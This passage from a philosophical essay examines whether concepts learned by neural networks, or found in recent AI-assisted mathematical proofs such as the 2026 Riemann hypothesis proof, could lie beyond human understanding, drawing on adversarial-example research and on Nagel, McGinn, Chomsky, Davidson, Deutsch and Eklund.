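Some failures occur earlier, in perception. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), showed that image classifiers can learn from patterns that people seem not to notice. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories and altered each one very slightly, so that an existing network would assign it to a different category chosen at random, then relabeled it with that category. To a person, the pictures in the new training set simply looked mislabeled, with dogs marked as ships, for example.

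A new network trained on those pictures got 63 percent right on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs, where guessing would give 10 percent. In a harder version, each category was relabeled as the next one in a fixed order, so anything visible consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got 44 percent. It must have learned patterns from the faint alterations that also occur in real photographs and predict what those photographs show.

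This doesn't hold for every adversarial example. In a reply published the same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing about real images. Ang Li and colleagues (2023) found that the patterns Ilyas and colleagues had identified were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as without labels. Some of these patterns may be specific to one style of training, which would make them unlikely to reflect a deep fact about the world that humans miss.

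People have some sensitivity to the alterations that fool machines. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues (2018) flashed altered pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and found that the alterations shifted people's answers. In Zhou and Firestone (2019), people guessed well above chance which label a machine had given to an image that fooled it. However, many of those images were plainly visible patterns, and Marin Dujmović and colleagues (2020) showed that the agreement depended heavily on which images and alternative labels the experimenters chose. The best evidence comes from Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), who gave people unlimited time to compare two altered versions of one picture. When asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, people tended to choose the one that had been altered toward "cat". The effect was small but consistent even when no pixel had changed by more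 than 2 steps on a scale of 256.

So people's visual systems register part of what the network uses, but too weakly for anyone to sort photographs by it. This may not be a limit on the concepts people can learn. Software can isolate a faint pattern and amplify it until it is easy to see, much as a camera can turn infrared light into visible colors. If people learned to classify the amplified patterns, the obstacle would have been their vision. If they saw the patterns clearly and still failed, we would have to return to the question of complexity.

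### When an aid removes a limit and when it hides one

Pencils and software extend what people can do, but it is less clear when they extend what people can understand. A schoolchild who multiplies two seven-digit numbers on paper couldn't do it mentally, but knows what each line is for and could find a mistake. Somebody who types the numbers into a calculator gets the same answer without needing to understand the steps. A useful test is to ask the person a question that the aid was not set up to answer, such as what happens to the product if one digit changes, or why the second line shifts to the left. Written work helps the person answer these questions in a way that a calculator alone mostly doesn't.

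Ten specialists may each understand one part of a long argument and take the rest on trust. If they can answer new questions about it by consulting one another, the group understands the argument, although no member does. If nobody can explain why the parts fit together, the group has only divided up the work of checking it. Someone who claims that a concept is inaccessible to humans should say whether a group counts as a learner.

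### Proofs that computers have checked

Mathematicians gained a great deal of material for testing these distinctions on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in complete detail. A small program called the kernel checks every inference.

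The mathematician Rubinstein (2026) records four such checks, all without errors, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. One used a second kernel that other programmers had written independently, and a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). The hypothesis is therefore proved. But a kernel only accepts or rejects steps. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, likewise noted that no human yet fully understands the proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

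A second case shows how experts can accept a proof that they don't fully understand. In October an unreleased OpenAI model proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. Five outside physicists reviewed the result. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the computer had already confirmed that the formal proof was valid, so the hard question was whether the theorem proved was the one announced. OpenAI's formal statement was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the physicists wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

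That work required a thorough grasp of what the theorem should state, but much less understanding of why it is true. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. By the standards set out earlier for possessing a concept, the physicists could recognize the result and reason with it before they understood why it holds.

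It is even possible to check one argument and understand a different one. OpenAI's September solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations for fluid flow, consisted of a paper and a proof checked in Lean. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anders Hansen and his team found that the two don't correspond, though Hansen believes the Lean version does solve the problem. A reader who understood the whole paper would still not know how the Lean proof works.

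### Did the proofs need new concepts?

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that in March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. A new connection would be much weaker evidence of anything beyond human reach than a new type of mathematics would.

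So far most of the evidence favors connections over new concepts. In early October OpenAI's model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result on the way to the full Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, of Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) that this proof uses many things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and a hostile blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, finds few new ideas in it. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the full Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. But Zador isn't a mathematician, and it is hard to rule out a new concept in an argument that nobody fully understands.

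An alien concept in Lean, if there is one, has an exact definition, because Lean accepts a new term only if it is defined from earlier ones, down to a few basic notions that any logician knows. The concept could therefore hardly be impossible to put into words, though people might still be able to state it without being able to use it, like the "likely" answers in the experiments with Gemma.

### Why people do not yet understand them

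Nearly every rival explanation in the table applies to these proofs. The teaching material is very poor. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano says of the Navier–Stokes manuscript, "The paper is not written for humans." The Riemann proof was two weeks old at the start of December, and it draws on so many fields that Alpöge says he lacked command of some of the mathematics Claude used.

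The length of the proof's first version did not show that the proof was too long for humans. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 47,000 hours to read its 17 million lines, or more than 23 years of full-time work. But according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge acknowledged that much of the code was unnecessary. On November 25, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take 211 hours to read at the same speed. A compact line may take much longer than ten seconds, and reading the proof would not amount to understanding it.

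People have also begun to extract the ideas. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes an analysis in which Rubinstein sets out the core argument in 15 steps. One of the argument's central ideas is a conflict between how divisible certain mathematical objects are and how large they can be. In a simple case familiar to any student, a whole number between −1,000 and 1,000 that is divisible by 1,024 must be zero.

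*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, with one hard estimate and two well-understood transformations of it. The estimate involves chains of about √x operations called theta lifts, where x is the number up to which one is counting primes. When x is a million, a chain has about 1,000 links, far more than anyone can hold in mind. But the construction repeats one kind of operation, so a person could in principle learn how one link works and how it joins the next.

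Human accounts also still lack a full derivation of the hard estimate. Rubinstein's 265-page draft reduces it to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis but does not derive the arithmetic bound it depends on. If any part of the proof is hard for humans to understand, it is probably this estimate.

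One precedent is the quasi-Riemann proof, which human experts had unpacked by October 19, less than two weeks after its release, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). A shortage of suitable people can also delay a proof more than a shortage of ability does. The physicist Edward Witten says of Yang–Mills in Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

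De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and conclude from the lack of understanding that the AI results aren't proofs, because a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and give people insight. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". The Lean files establish that the theorem is true whatever we call them, and that gives mathematicians a good reason to keep looking for an explanation. Tao, in a lecture that McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to put more weight on "proof digestion", which includes searching for a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Until people have made that search, we can infer little about the difficulty of the theorem from the difficulty of its first proof.

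### Concepts that do not compress

The strongest evidence for inaccessibility that researchers could realistically gather would combine failed teaching with a measurement of the concept itself. Suppose a network predicts some disease with 90 percent accuracy, and with 70 percent accuracy when researchers delete one of its concepts. They then look for the best simplified stand-in that fits within a budget k, where k is the most that a trained person can handle with the stated aids. The share of the concept's usefulness that survives is

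R(k) = (accuracy with the stand-in − accuracy without the concept) / (accuracy with the concept − accuracy without it).

If the best stand-in within human capacity gives 72 percent, R is 0.1, and people can learn only a rough approximation of the concept. If a stand-in ten times as complex gives 88 percent, R rises to 0.9, which shows that the concept has usable structure that doesn't fit within human capacity.

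The budget should measure how much a person has to remember from each step to the next, and how many steps there are. Take the rule "an odd number of these five features are present", with every combination equally common. Any rule that uses only four of the features will be right exactly half the time, so doing better than chance requires all five, one more than Halford's limit. Yet a child can apply the rule by going through the features one at a time and remembering only whether the count so far is odd or even.

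At the other extreme is a category that someone creates by tossing a coin for each combination of 20 yes-or-no features. The full list has 1,048,576 entries, and almost certainly no rule much shorter than the list could describe it. People could look up the entries but would never understand the category, because it has no pattern to learn. A network couldn't predict unseen entries either. A network that does well on new cases must have found a regularity more compact than a list of cases. A candidate for an alien concept would therefore have to fall between the extremes, compact enough for a network with billions of parameters to learn but too intricate for a person with a notebook.

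Researchers would also have to check their estimate of human capacity by teaching people a familiar concept just inside the budget and confirming that they learn it. A harder problem is that R(k) depends on the best stand-in found so far. For a concept with many variables, researchers have no practical way to prove that a shorter description doesn't exist, and the Riemann proof shrank by more than 99 percent in five days. The search would therefore need the strongest AI systems available, run until further effort stops producing improvements. Those systems would also have to be free to introduce new terms and theories, since a single word like "odd" can replace a formula that would otherwise grow with every feature added.

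## Whether any concept could lie beyond human thought

Experiments can't settle whether any concept is beyond all humans. Nobody can try every lesson on every person, so failures to teach a concept don't prove that it is inaccessible, and each success shows only that one concept is accessible. Some philosophers have argued from the nature of minds that there are probably truths people can't grasp. Others have argued from the nature of language or explanation that the idea of such truths makes no sense. If the second group is right, every failure to learn a machine's concept has a more ordinary cause, even if nobody ever finds it.

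### Why human minds might have limits

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel begins his argument with people whose mental age stays at about nine for life. They will never understand some truths because they can't acquire the concepts involved. Nagel then imagines beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above those people's. Such beings might understand things we could never conceive of. Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* that Nagel is arguing against the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. Nagel considers this thesis a form of idealism, and writes that the idea that human thought limits what the universe contains seems "crazily self-important" at first sight.

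The analogy makes such limits easy to imagine, but it is weaker as evidence that we have them. Other adults can list concepts that a person with a mental age of nine lacks, but nobody can list the concepts that humanity lacks. The argument also depends on who "we" are. Edward takes Nagel to mean people whose faculties are not dramatically better or worse than his own. If a brain implant let someone grasp a new concept, that person would no longer be one of us in this sense, and the concept would still be out of our reach. Someone who counts the implant as an aid would say a human had learned the concept.

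*Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (McGinn, 1989) gives the standard definition of such a limit. A type of mind M is *cognitively closed* to a property P if "the concept-forming procedures at M's disposal cannot extend to a grasp of P". Closure applies to a type of mind, so one person's failure to grasp P doesn't establish it. It also depends on which concepts a mind could form, so Newton wasn't closed to genes even though he had no concept of them. P can be real even if M is closed to it, just as ultraviolet light is real although people can't see it.

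To show how closure might work, McGinn describes a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives, as David Hume thought human minds did. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms. It might wonder why water boils, but it could never find out. McGinn believes people are similarly limited with consciousness, because neither introspection nor the study of the brain can give them a concept of whatever links consciousness to the brain. His view of consciousness is controversial, but the definition of closure doesn't depend on it.

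The linguist Noam Chomsky gives a biological reason to expect limits on human thought. He distinguishes problems, which fall within our cognitive capacities, from mysteries, which don't. A child can learn a language from little evidence because the child's mind is built to consider only certain kinds of language, and the same structure puts other kinds out of reach. In *Dewey Lectures*, Chomsky (2014) applies the same point to thought in general and calls it a truism. He compares the brain to the nervous system of the gut, whose structure determines what it can and can't do. The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, calls the idea epistemic boundedness and explains it as built-in constraints on the problems people can solve.

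This is a good argument that some ideas come to us more easily than others, but it is less convincing that some could never come to us. People keep finding ways around their first guesses, and children today learn that the Earth moves. Chomsky allows that some ideas may merely be too remote for anyone to reach in practice. *The end of inquiry?* contrasts hitting a brick wall with getting bogged down in a swamp. If human limits are like a swamp, no sharp line separates learnable concepts from inaccessible ones, and where we draw one will depend on how much time and help we allow.

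### The rat and the prime numbers

Chomsky's favorite illustration is a rat in a maze. According to the blog post *Cognitive Capacity*, rats can learn very complicated mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth and so on). A dog can't learn what a prime number is either. Since humans are also evolved animals, it seems likely that some concept is beyond us in the same way.

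An argument from analogy can only make its conclusion plausible. Demircioğlu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, compares the argument for cognitive closure to Thomas Reid's suggestion that other planets might have life because, like the Earth, they get light from the sun and have moons. How much such an argument supports its conclusion depends on whether the similarities are relevant.

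Dennett (1991) points out in *The Brain and its Boundaries* that a monkey can't understand what an electron is but isn't baffled, because it can't understand the question either, whereas people can ask about consciousness and free will. Language also gives us an unlimited supply of sentences, and if we can understand all of them, he asks why we couldn't understand the ones that state the answers. He challenges McGinn to produce a creature that definitely understands a question and definitely can't understand the answer. Kriegel (2003) argues that no such creature could exist, because understanding a question requires understanding its possible answers.

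An example that Edward invented for another purpose nearly meets the challenge. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and show how on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that the child will only ever follow simpler cases. The child understands the question and every word of the answer, and in a loose sense knows what an answer would be like, but still can't understand the answer. The case is imaginary, so it isn't the empirical example Dennett asked for, but it seems possible.

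The chess example also shows a gap in the argument from language. A grammatical English sentence can have ten thousand clauses, and nobody could understand such a sentence by reading it. To claim that people can understand every sentence, we have to ignore the limits of memory and attention, which are the limits in dispute. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn counts the inability to follow very long or involved sentences as one kind of closure.

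Demircioğlu defends the analogy by distinguishing linguistic from non-linguistic closure. If a dog is closed to a property only because it can't understand questions about it, human language might free us from that limit. But some animal closure has other causes. Dennett himself grants that a chimpanzee may easily grasp things that a dog or a dolphin can't. None of these animals has a human language, so something else must explain the difference, and it may limit humans too.

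Asking a question may also take very little understanding. Demircioğlu points out that anyone can ask, "What is that property that theoretical physicists call 'space–time'?" Anyone can likewise ask what feature 7541 in Gemma 2 2B responds to, but asking hardly shows that they would understand the answer. McGinn, in *Interrogative Closure*, suggests that there may be questions people can't even ask because they lack the concepts. Networks might expose limits of that kind, because a feature number lets people ask about something they would otherwise never have thought of.

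Dennett's best point is that any claim about the limits of human thought has to account for what people can do with computers, since our brains couldn't grasp long division without paper or a blackboard. He still accepts that some phenomena might always be beyond human understanding, but he objects to McGinn's confidence that consciousness is one of them.

### Davidson on languages that nobody could translate

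Donald Davidson raises a more radical objection in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). If it succeeds, we can't even make sense of minds whose concepts are completely unlike ours.

1. Creatures with completely alien concepts would have a language that we could not translate at all.
2. To know that it was a language, we would need some sign of this other than our ability to translate it.
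3. The most promising sign is that its sentences fit the evidence. But a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so the sign would be that most of the sentences are true.
4. We have no grasp of what it is for sentences in another language to be true apart from translating them.
5. We can therefore make no sense of a language that we could not translate at all.

In a quicker version of the argument, any evidence that we can't interpret some activity is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson agrees with the conclusion but thinks it needs an argument, because this version more or less defines a language as something we can translate. He also considers the suggestion that a language is whatever organizes the world or experience. Organizing a closet means arranging the shoes and shirts in it, and similarly a language that organized the world would have to pick out things in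 the world. If it picked out the same things we do, we could translate at least some of it.

The fourth step relies on the logician Alfred Tarski. He required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each of its sentences, a statement of the form

*s* is true if and only if *p*,

where *p* is a translation of *s* into the language of the theory. For German, one such statement is: "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, there is nothing to write after "if and only if". Davidson concludes that we can't separate the idea of truth in a language from the idea of translating it.

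The appeal to Tarski is probably the weakest step. His requirement is a standard for theories of truth for languages we can already translate. It doesn't follow that a sentence we can't translate can't be true, or that we could have no reason to think it is. A child can have good reason to believe that a physics textbook is mostly true without being able to restate any of it.

McGinn reaches a more cautious conclusion through a different argument in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*. To think about someone's concept of red, we need the concept of red ourselves. So either we share the aliens' concepts, in which case they aren't alien, or we can only point at them without knowing what they are. He concludes that we can't form a real idea of a wholly alien set of concepts, but allows that such sets may exist. Researchers can do little more than point at an unexplained feature at first,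 but that is enough to begin investigating it.

### Applying the argument to a network

Davidson was writing about speakers, whose words are the main evidence of what they think. With a network, researchers can observe the use of a concept without translating anything the network produces. Suppose a network forecasts the wind at a weather station, and its average error doubles when researchers delete one feature. Even if they can't describe the feature, they know it carries information about the weather, and they can find out when it is active and which forecasts it changes. This seems to be a sign of getting the world right that doesn't depend on translation, which Davidson thought we couldn't have.

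A defender of Davidson could reply that the researchers have already translated a great deal, since they know that the output is a wind speed, in familiar units, for a particular place and time. Without that knowledge, they couldn't tell a good forecast from a bad one. The defender could also deny that the feature is a concept, because it isn't part of a language. But that would only show that Davidson's argument doesn't apply to learned concepts, which are ways of grouping cases and need not belong to a language.

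The reply about units and places is correct, and it means that our failure to explain the feature is only a partial failure of translation. Davidson grants that one language may have a predicate that matches no predicate in another, and says we can make sense of this if the gap is local and we can translate most of the rest. A concept that nobody can describe, in a network whose inputs and outputs people understand, is a gap of this kind.

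Davidson rejects a sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", a similar kind of boat. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word differently. To interpret the friend at all, we have to assume that most of what the friend believes is true, and then choose the interpretation that makes the best overall sense. Davidson thinks no evidence can force us to choose one interpretation over the other.

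OpenAI's sentiment neuron raises the same problem. Where its activation doesn't match people's judgments of sentiment, it may be tracking sentiment inaccurately or tracking something else accurately. Researchers can experiment on the neuron, which they can't do with a friend. If the mismatches follow a pattern and removing them makes the model's predictions worse, the neuron is probably tracking something other than sentiment. This evidence doesn't force a choice between the two interpretations in Davidson's sense, but it can make one much more reasonable.

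Many small gaps in understanding might add up to a large one. Davidson imagines that we can translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, while Saturnians can translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that they were really translating it. The same question arises if a powerful model explains its concepts to a weaker one, which then explains them to people. But researchers could check each link by testing whether the explanation helps its recipient predict the first model's behavior on new cases. If the explanations helped at every step except the last, where people received them, researchers would have good evidence that other minds could learn a concept those people had not learned.

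Translation doesn't guarantee understanding. Edward uses the chess example to show that Davidson's argument, even if sound, leaves room for truths that nobody can grasp. The players can explain the checkmate entirely in words the child knows, yet the child can't follow the explanation. Superior beings might likewise make statements that could be translated into English but that no human could follow. An alien concept could therefore have an accurate English definition. The philosophers Matti Eklund and Richardson have explored another possibility, that translation might fail because the other language is built differently from ours.

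### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. He accepts that explanations can be too long or complicated for an unaided person, but attributes this only to limits of speed and memory, which people can make up for by using computers or taking longer. He argues that if another mind could understand something people never could, even with such help, the world would not be explicable, and he regards that idea as an appeal to the supernatural.

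The claim gets some of its appeal from a result in the theory of computation. Given enough time and memory, a universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can. A person with paper and a list of instructions can do the same, so someone could work through a network's calculations by hand. Gemma 2 2B has more than two billion parameters and does roughly one multiplication per parameter to produce each word or word fragment. At ten seconds per multiplication, without a break, a person would need more than 600 years to produce one word.

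Deutsch's view allows for concepts that are inaccessible to a person with a notebook and a normal lifespan. A concept could demand so much speed or memory that no human would ever acquire it. He and McGinn may differ here mainly over what to call a limit, since McGinn counts failures of memory as closure.

The more important gap is between carrying out a computation and understanding it. John Searle illustrated this in 1980 with a man who understands no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. Similarly, someone who spent 600 years multiplying might produce Gemma's next word and learn nothing about why it was the right one. So the ability to carry out any computation is not enough to make people universal explainers.

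Deutsch could answer that if another mind understands the concept, its understanding is a computation, so a human brain with enough added memory could run it. But it isn't obvious that the person would then understand the concept. If the new program ran alongside the person's own thoughts, the case would resemble Searle's Chinese room. If it replaced them, the brain would be running somebody else's mind. By Nagel's standard, as Edward interprets it, even a person who came to understand the concept that way might no longer be one of us.

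Fodor had a worry similar to Deutsch's, although he believed that human minds are bounded. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn's book in the London Review of Books, he asked how an explanation of consciousness that only God could follow would differ from no explanation at all. For concepts in networks, we might be able to observe the difference. If other models could use an explanation to answer new questions and people could not, that would be some reason to call it an explanation for them but not for us.

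### Representing a truth without finding it intuitive

Whether people can understand something also depends on what "understand" means. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish two kinds of limit. Under *representational closure*, people can't produce the true theory of something. Under *psychological closure*, they can't get an intuitive grasp of the true theory, even if they have it. Either limit can occur without the other, so there are four possible situations.

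| Can people produce the true theory? | What can they grasp intuitively? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The true theory | The Earth goes around the sun |
| Yes | Not the true theory | Quantum superposition, if it never becomes intuitive |
| No | A false theory | Ptolemy's astronomy, for people who had nothing better |
| No | Not the true theory, even if someone gave it to them | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

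Most people can't picture a quantum particle in a superposition of two locations, but physicists can still describe its behavior accurately with Schrödinger's equation. Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of overlooking such cases. He sets out to show that people can't produce a theory of consciousness, but in their view he shows only that consciousness bewilders us. They think he confuses the two claims because "understanding" something can mean either having a theory of it or finding it intuitive.

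The charge of equivocation fits many of McGinn's remarks, such as his description of the link between brain and mind as "miraculous, eerie, even faintly comic". It is less fair to his argument that neither introspection nor brain research could supply the missing concept, because that argument is about which theories people can form, not only about how a theory would feel. Vlerick and Boudry also reply that he never examines what science might achieve, which seems a better objection. They claim to show only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is free of closure.

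Whether gravity lies beyond human thought depends on what counts as understanding it. Chomsky recalls that Newton and Leibniz both found it inconceivable that bodies could act on one another without contact. Later physicists settled for theories they could understand, about a world that remained unintelligible in the older sense. Chomsky takes this as evidence of a permanent mystery, but Vlerick and Boudry could count it as a success, because physicists have an accurate theory and can use it.

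A similar disagreement could arise over a machine's concept. Suppose researchers find an exact definition that runs to forty pages and nobody finds it intuitive. If they can use it to work out what would happen in new situations, and to explain which parts matter and why, they understand a good deal, even if it never feels natural. If they can only ask a computer to confirm that each line is correct, they understand much less. Vlerick and Boudry say that representational understanding requires a coherent web of ideas and not just a correct statement. Mathematicians have had a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis since November 2026, so they have a correct statement, but they are still working out how the ideas behind it fit together.

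### How much room each view leaves

| View | Could a concept be inaccessible to humans? | By which standard of possession |
|---|---|---|
| Nagel, McGinn, Chomsky and Fodor | Yes, and their arguments make it likely | Potentially any, since some concepts may be ones we can't form at all |
| Davidson | Yes, if we can translate most of the rest | Any for a concept we can't translate; reasoning or understanding why for one whose translation we can't follow |
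| Dennett | Possibly, but McGinn has not established a case | Understanding why, even with the best available aids |
| Deutsch | Not in principle, but possibly within a lifetime | Reasoning or understanding why, when time or memory runs out |
| Vlerick and Boudry | They leave this open | Understanding why, if this has to include an intuitive grasp |

These answers depend heavily on whether people may use aids. If they may use the network itself, they can recognize instances of any concept it has, and classify new cases, by running it and reading off the feature. They can also change a case and run the network again, which answers many questions about what would follow. By those standards, a concept that a working network has learned can hardly be beyond someone with a copy of the network and a computer. Without aids, a concept may fail the same standards simply because people can't see well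 enough or remember enough digits.

People can't learn why the concept works just by running the network. An explanation might be too complex for anyone to follow, or might depend on ideas that human minds can't form. Only Deutsch holds that people could always understand the explanation, given enough time and help.

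## Concepts that differ in structure and not only in content

The tests so far treat a learned concept as something like an adjective, which applies to some texts, X-rays or chess positions and not to others. The difficulty is finding out which ones and why. But a representation might be hard to explain because it doesn't work like an adjective or any other part of human language.

The philosopher Matti Eklund introduces this possibility in *Three Kinds of Alienness* (2024) with a story about an explorer who returns from a planet whose inhabitants have successful science but no nouns, verbs or adjectives. Their words belong to categories that no human language has. She learns their language by living among them. They learn hers too, but find it incredible that reality could contain objects with properties, as her sentences seem to require.

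Eklund calls such a language alien, but it isn't alien in the strict sense, because the explorer learned it. A representation can be structurally different from ours and still be accessible, and an inaccessible concept might have an ordinary structure.

### Three grades of strangeness

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) describes a case in which researchers investigate why people in a community have begun to die younger. They give a data-mining system medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and finds it in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. English may have no word or phrase for what these have in common. But we know the system is sorting things, so its output works like a predicate, an expression such as "is contagious" that describes an object.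 Cappelen and Dever suggest that people might learn the predicate from examples or make do with a similar one of their own.

They then imagine an AI that draws maps and keeps redesigning its methods. It might merge relations of space, time and politics, and use symbols that have meaning only in relation to one another, until nobody could recognize the results as maps. They add that even the English sentences of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, might express constraints on probabilities rather than claims that are true or false.

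In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes three grades of strangeness. A sentence's truth condition is how the world has to be for it to be true.

| Grade | What is unfamiliar | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strange predicate | Which things the expression applies to | The factor shared by patients, birds and weather |
| Unfamiliar logical category | How the parts of a sentence help to fix its truth condition | Sentences with no names or predicates |
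| No truth conditions | What a whole sentence does | A rule for changing probabilities |

Eklund compares the strange predicates to "grue" and doesn't count them as alien, even if some are so odd that people could never learn them in practice. He points out in *Varieties of Alienness* that it is hard to believe "the emerald is grue" has a different structure from "the emerald is green". By this standard, most of the candidates researchers have found in networks are at best strange predicates.

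### Why looking strange is not enough

Eklund's example of an unfamiliar logical category is a language that the philosopher Agustín Rayo devised. Its sentences are strings of symbols, all of the same category, and they correspond to sets of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Eklund compares their structure to that of coordinates. For a toy version, take eight possible worlds, numbered 1 to 8, and two symbols. Each symbol in a string keeps half of the worlds that remain, *a* the lower half and *b* the upper half:

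a → {1, 2, 3, 4}
ab → {3, 4}
aba → {3}.

The sentence "ab" is true if the actual world is number 3 or 4. It therefore has a truth condition, although neither symbol seems to name or describe an object.

A skeptic could still argue that "Aba" may apply three predicates to the actual world and just omit its name. The string is true in the same case as the English sentence "The actual world's number is at most 4, leaves a remainder of 3 or 0 when divided by 4, and is odd."

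The same doubt applies to the philosopher Peter Sullivan's suggestion that a language whose expressions were all of one type would be altogether alien to us. "Socrates Plato" isn't an English sentence, but we could easily adopt the convention that two names side by side state an identity. "Socrates Plato" would then be a false sentence meaning that Socrates is Plato. Similarly, "mortal senile wise" could mean that something is mortal, senile and wise.

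Anyone who offers an example of a supposedly alien sentence faces what Eklund calls the disguise objection. If they explain the sentence in English, listeners can reply that it was a familiar sentence in disguise. If they can only repeat it, listeners can doubt that it means anything. Eklund thinks the objection makes it hard to prove by example that structurally different languages are possible, but that it doesn't show they are impossible.

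A language can treat the parts of a sentence alike and still have a familiar structure. In "Socrates is wise", the name refers to someone and the predicate is true of him. In *Alien Structure and Themes From Analytic Philosophy*, Eklund imagines a language whose expressions don't divide into these two roles, so that each is only "true with" another. But a sentence "FG" might mean that there are equally many Fs and Gs, which treats F and G alike but still expresses a relation between them.

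Eklund argues for such languages mainly by asking "why not?" He says it would be something of a miracle if familiar languages contained every kind of expression there could be. Mistaken theories of our languages may describe other possible ones. For example, the logician Gottlob Frege held that predicates refer to things that no name can refer to. If he was wrong about English, he may still have described how some other language could work. This argument is a good reason to expect languages somewhat different from ours, but a weaker reason to expect languages with nothing familiar in them, as Eklund acknowledges.

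Whether Rayo's language is really different depends on what counts as a real difference, and Eklund lists three options. A *superficialist* counts surface differences as real, so Rayo's strings would qualify. On a *metaphysics-first* view, we first have to decide what kinds of propositions there are, and if they all consist of objects with properties or relations, no language can be structurally different. On a *cognition-first* view, the answer depends on how users process the sentences. If they turn "ab" into "a stands in relation R to b" before thinking about it, the difference is only superficial.

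The superficialist standard is too easy for neural networks to meet. An activation is a list of coordinates, so every network would count as structurally different, even one trained only to tell cats from dogs. The cognition-first standard is more useful because researchers can investigate how a network processes its representations, but Eklund isn't sure he accepts that standard.

### Saying "ouch"

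A representation without truth conditions can still be understood. "Ouch" expresses pain without claiming anything, while "I am in pain" reports the pain and can be true or false. Cappelen and Dever use such pairs to show how people might understand a machine whose contents they can't translate. Someone who takes "ouch" to mean "I am in pain" gets the meaning wrong but still understands the speaker fairly well.

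Feature 14325 in Gemma 2 2B, which affects the model's uncertainty about the next word, may be a representation of this kind. Perhaps it doesn't describe the world and only changes how widely the model spreads its predictions. It would then be a constraint on probabilities, much like the contents Cappelen and Dever imagined for GPT-3. Researchers still described its role in a short phrase, so even a representation in the third row of the table may be easy for people to understand.

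Eklund thinks a more surprising case would be sentences that describe the world, as ours do, but aim at something other than truth. Some philosophers have tried to explain meaning in terms of proof. In a language that worked this way, the standard for "there is life on Mars" would be whether someone could prove it, which might differ from whether there is life on Mars.

### Describing a structure and presenting it

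In *Alien Structure* (2024), Eklund argues that being able to discuss all these possibilities in English doesn't show that English can represent them, because describing a structure is different from presenting it. We describe an unfamiliar structure when we say, for example, that some language has expressions that refer to something other than objects. To present the structure, a sentence has to represent it truly or, on a stronger reading, have a form that matches it. "Socrates is wise" has a part for the man and a part for his wisdom. If we stipulate that "A" means the same thing, "A" is true whenever the sentence is, but its form doesn't display an object with a property.

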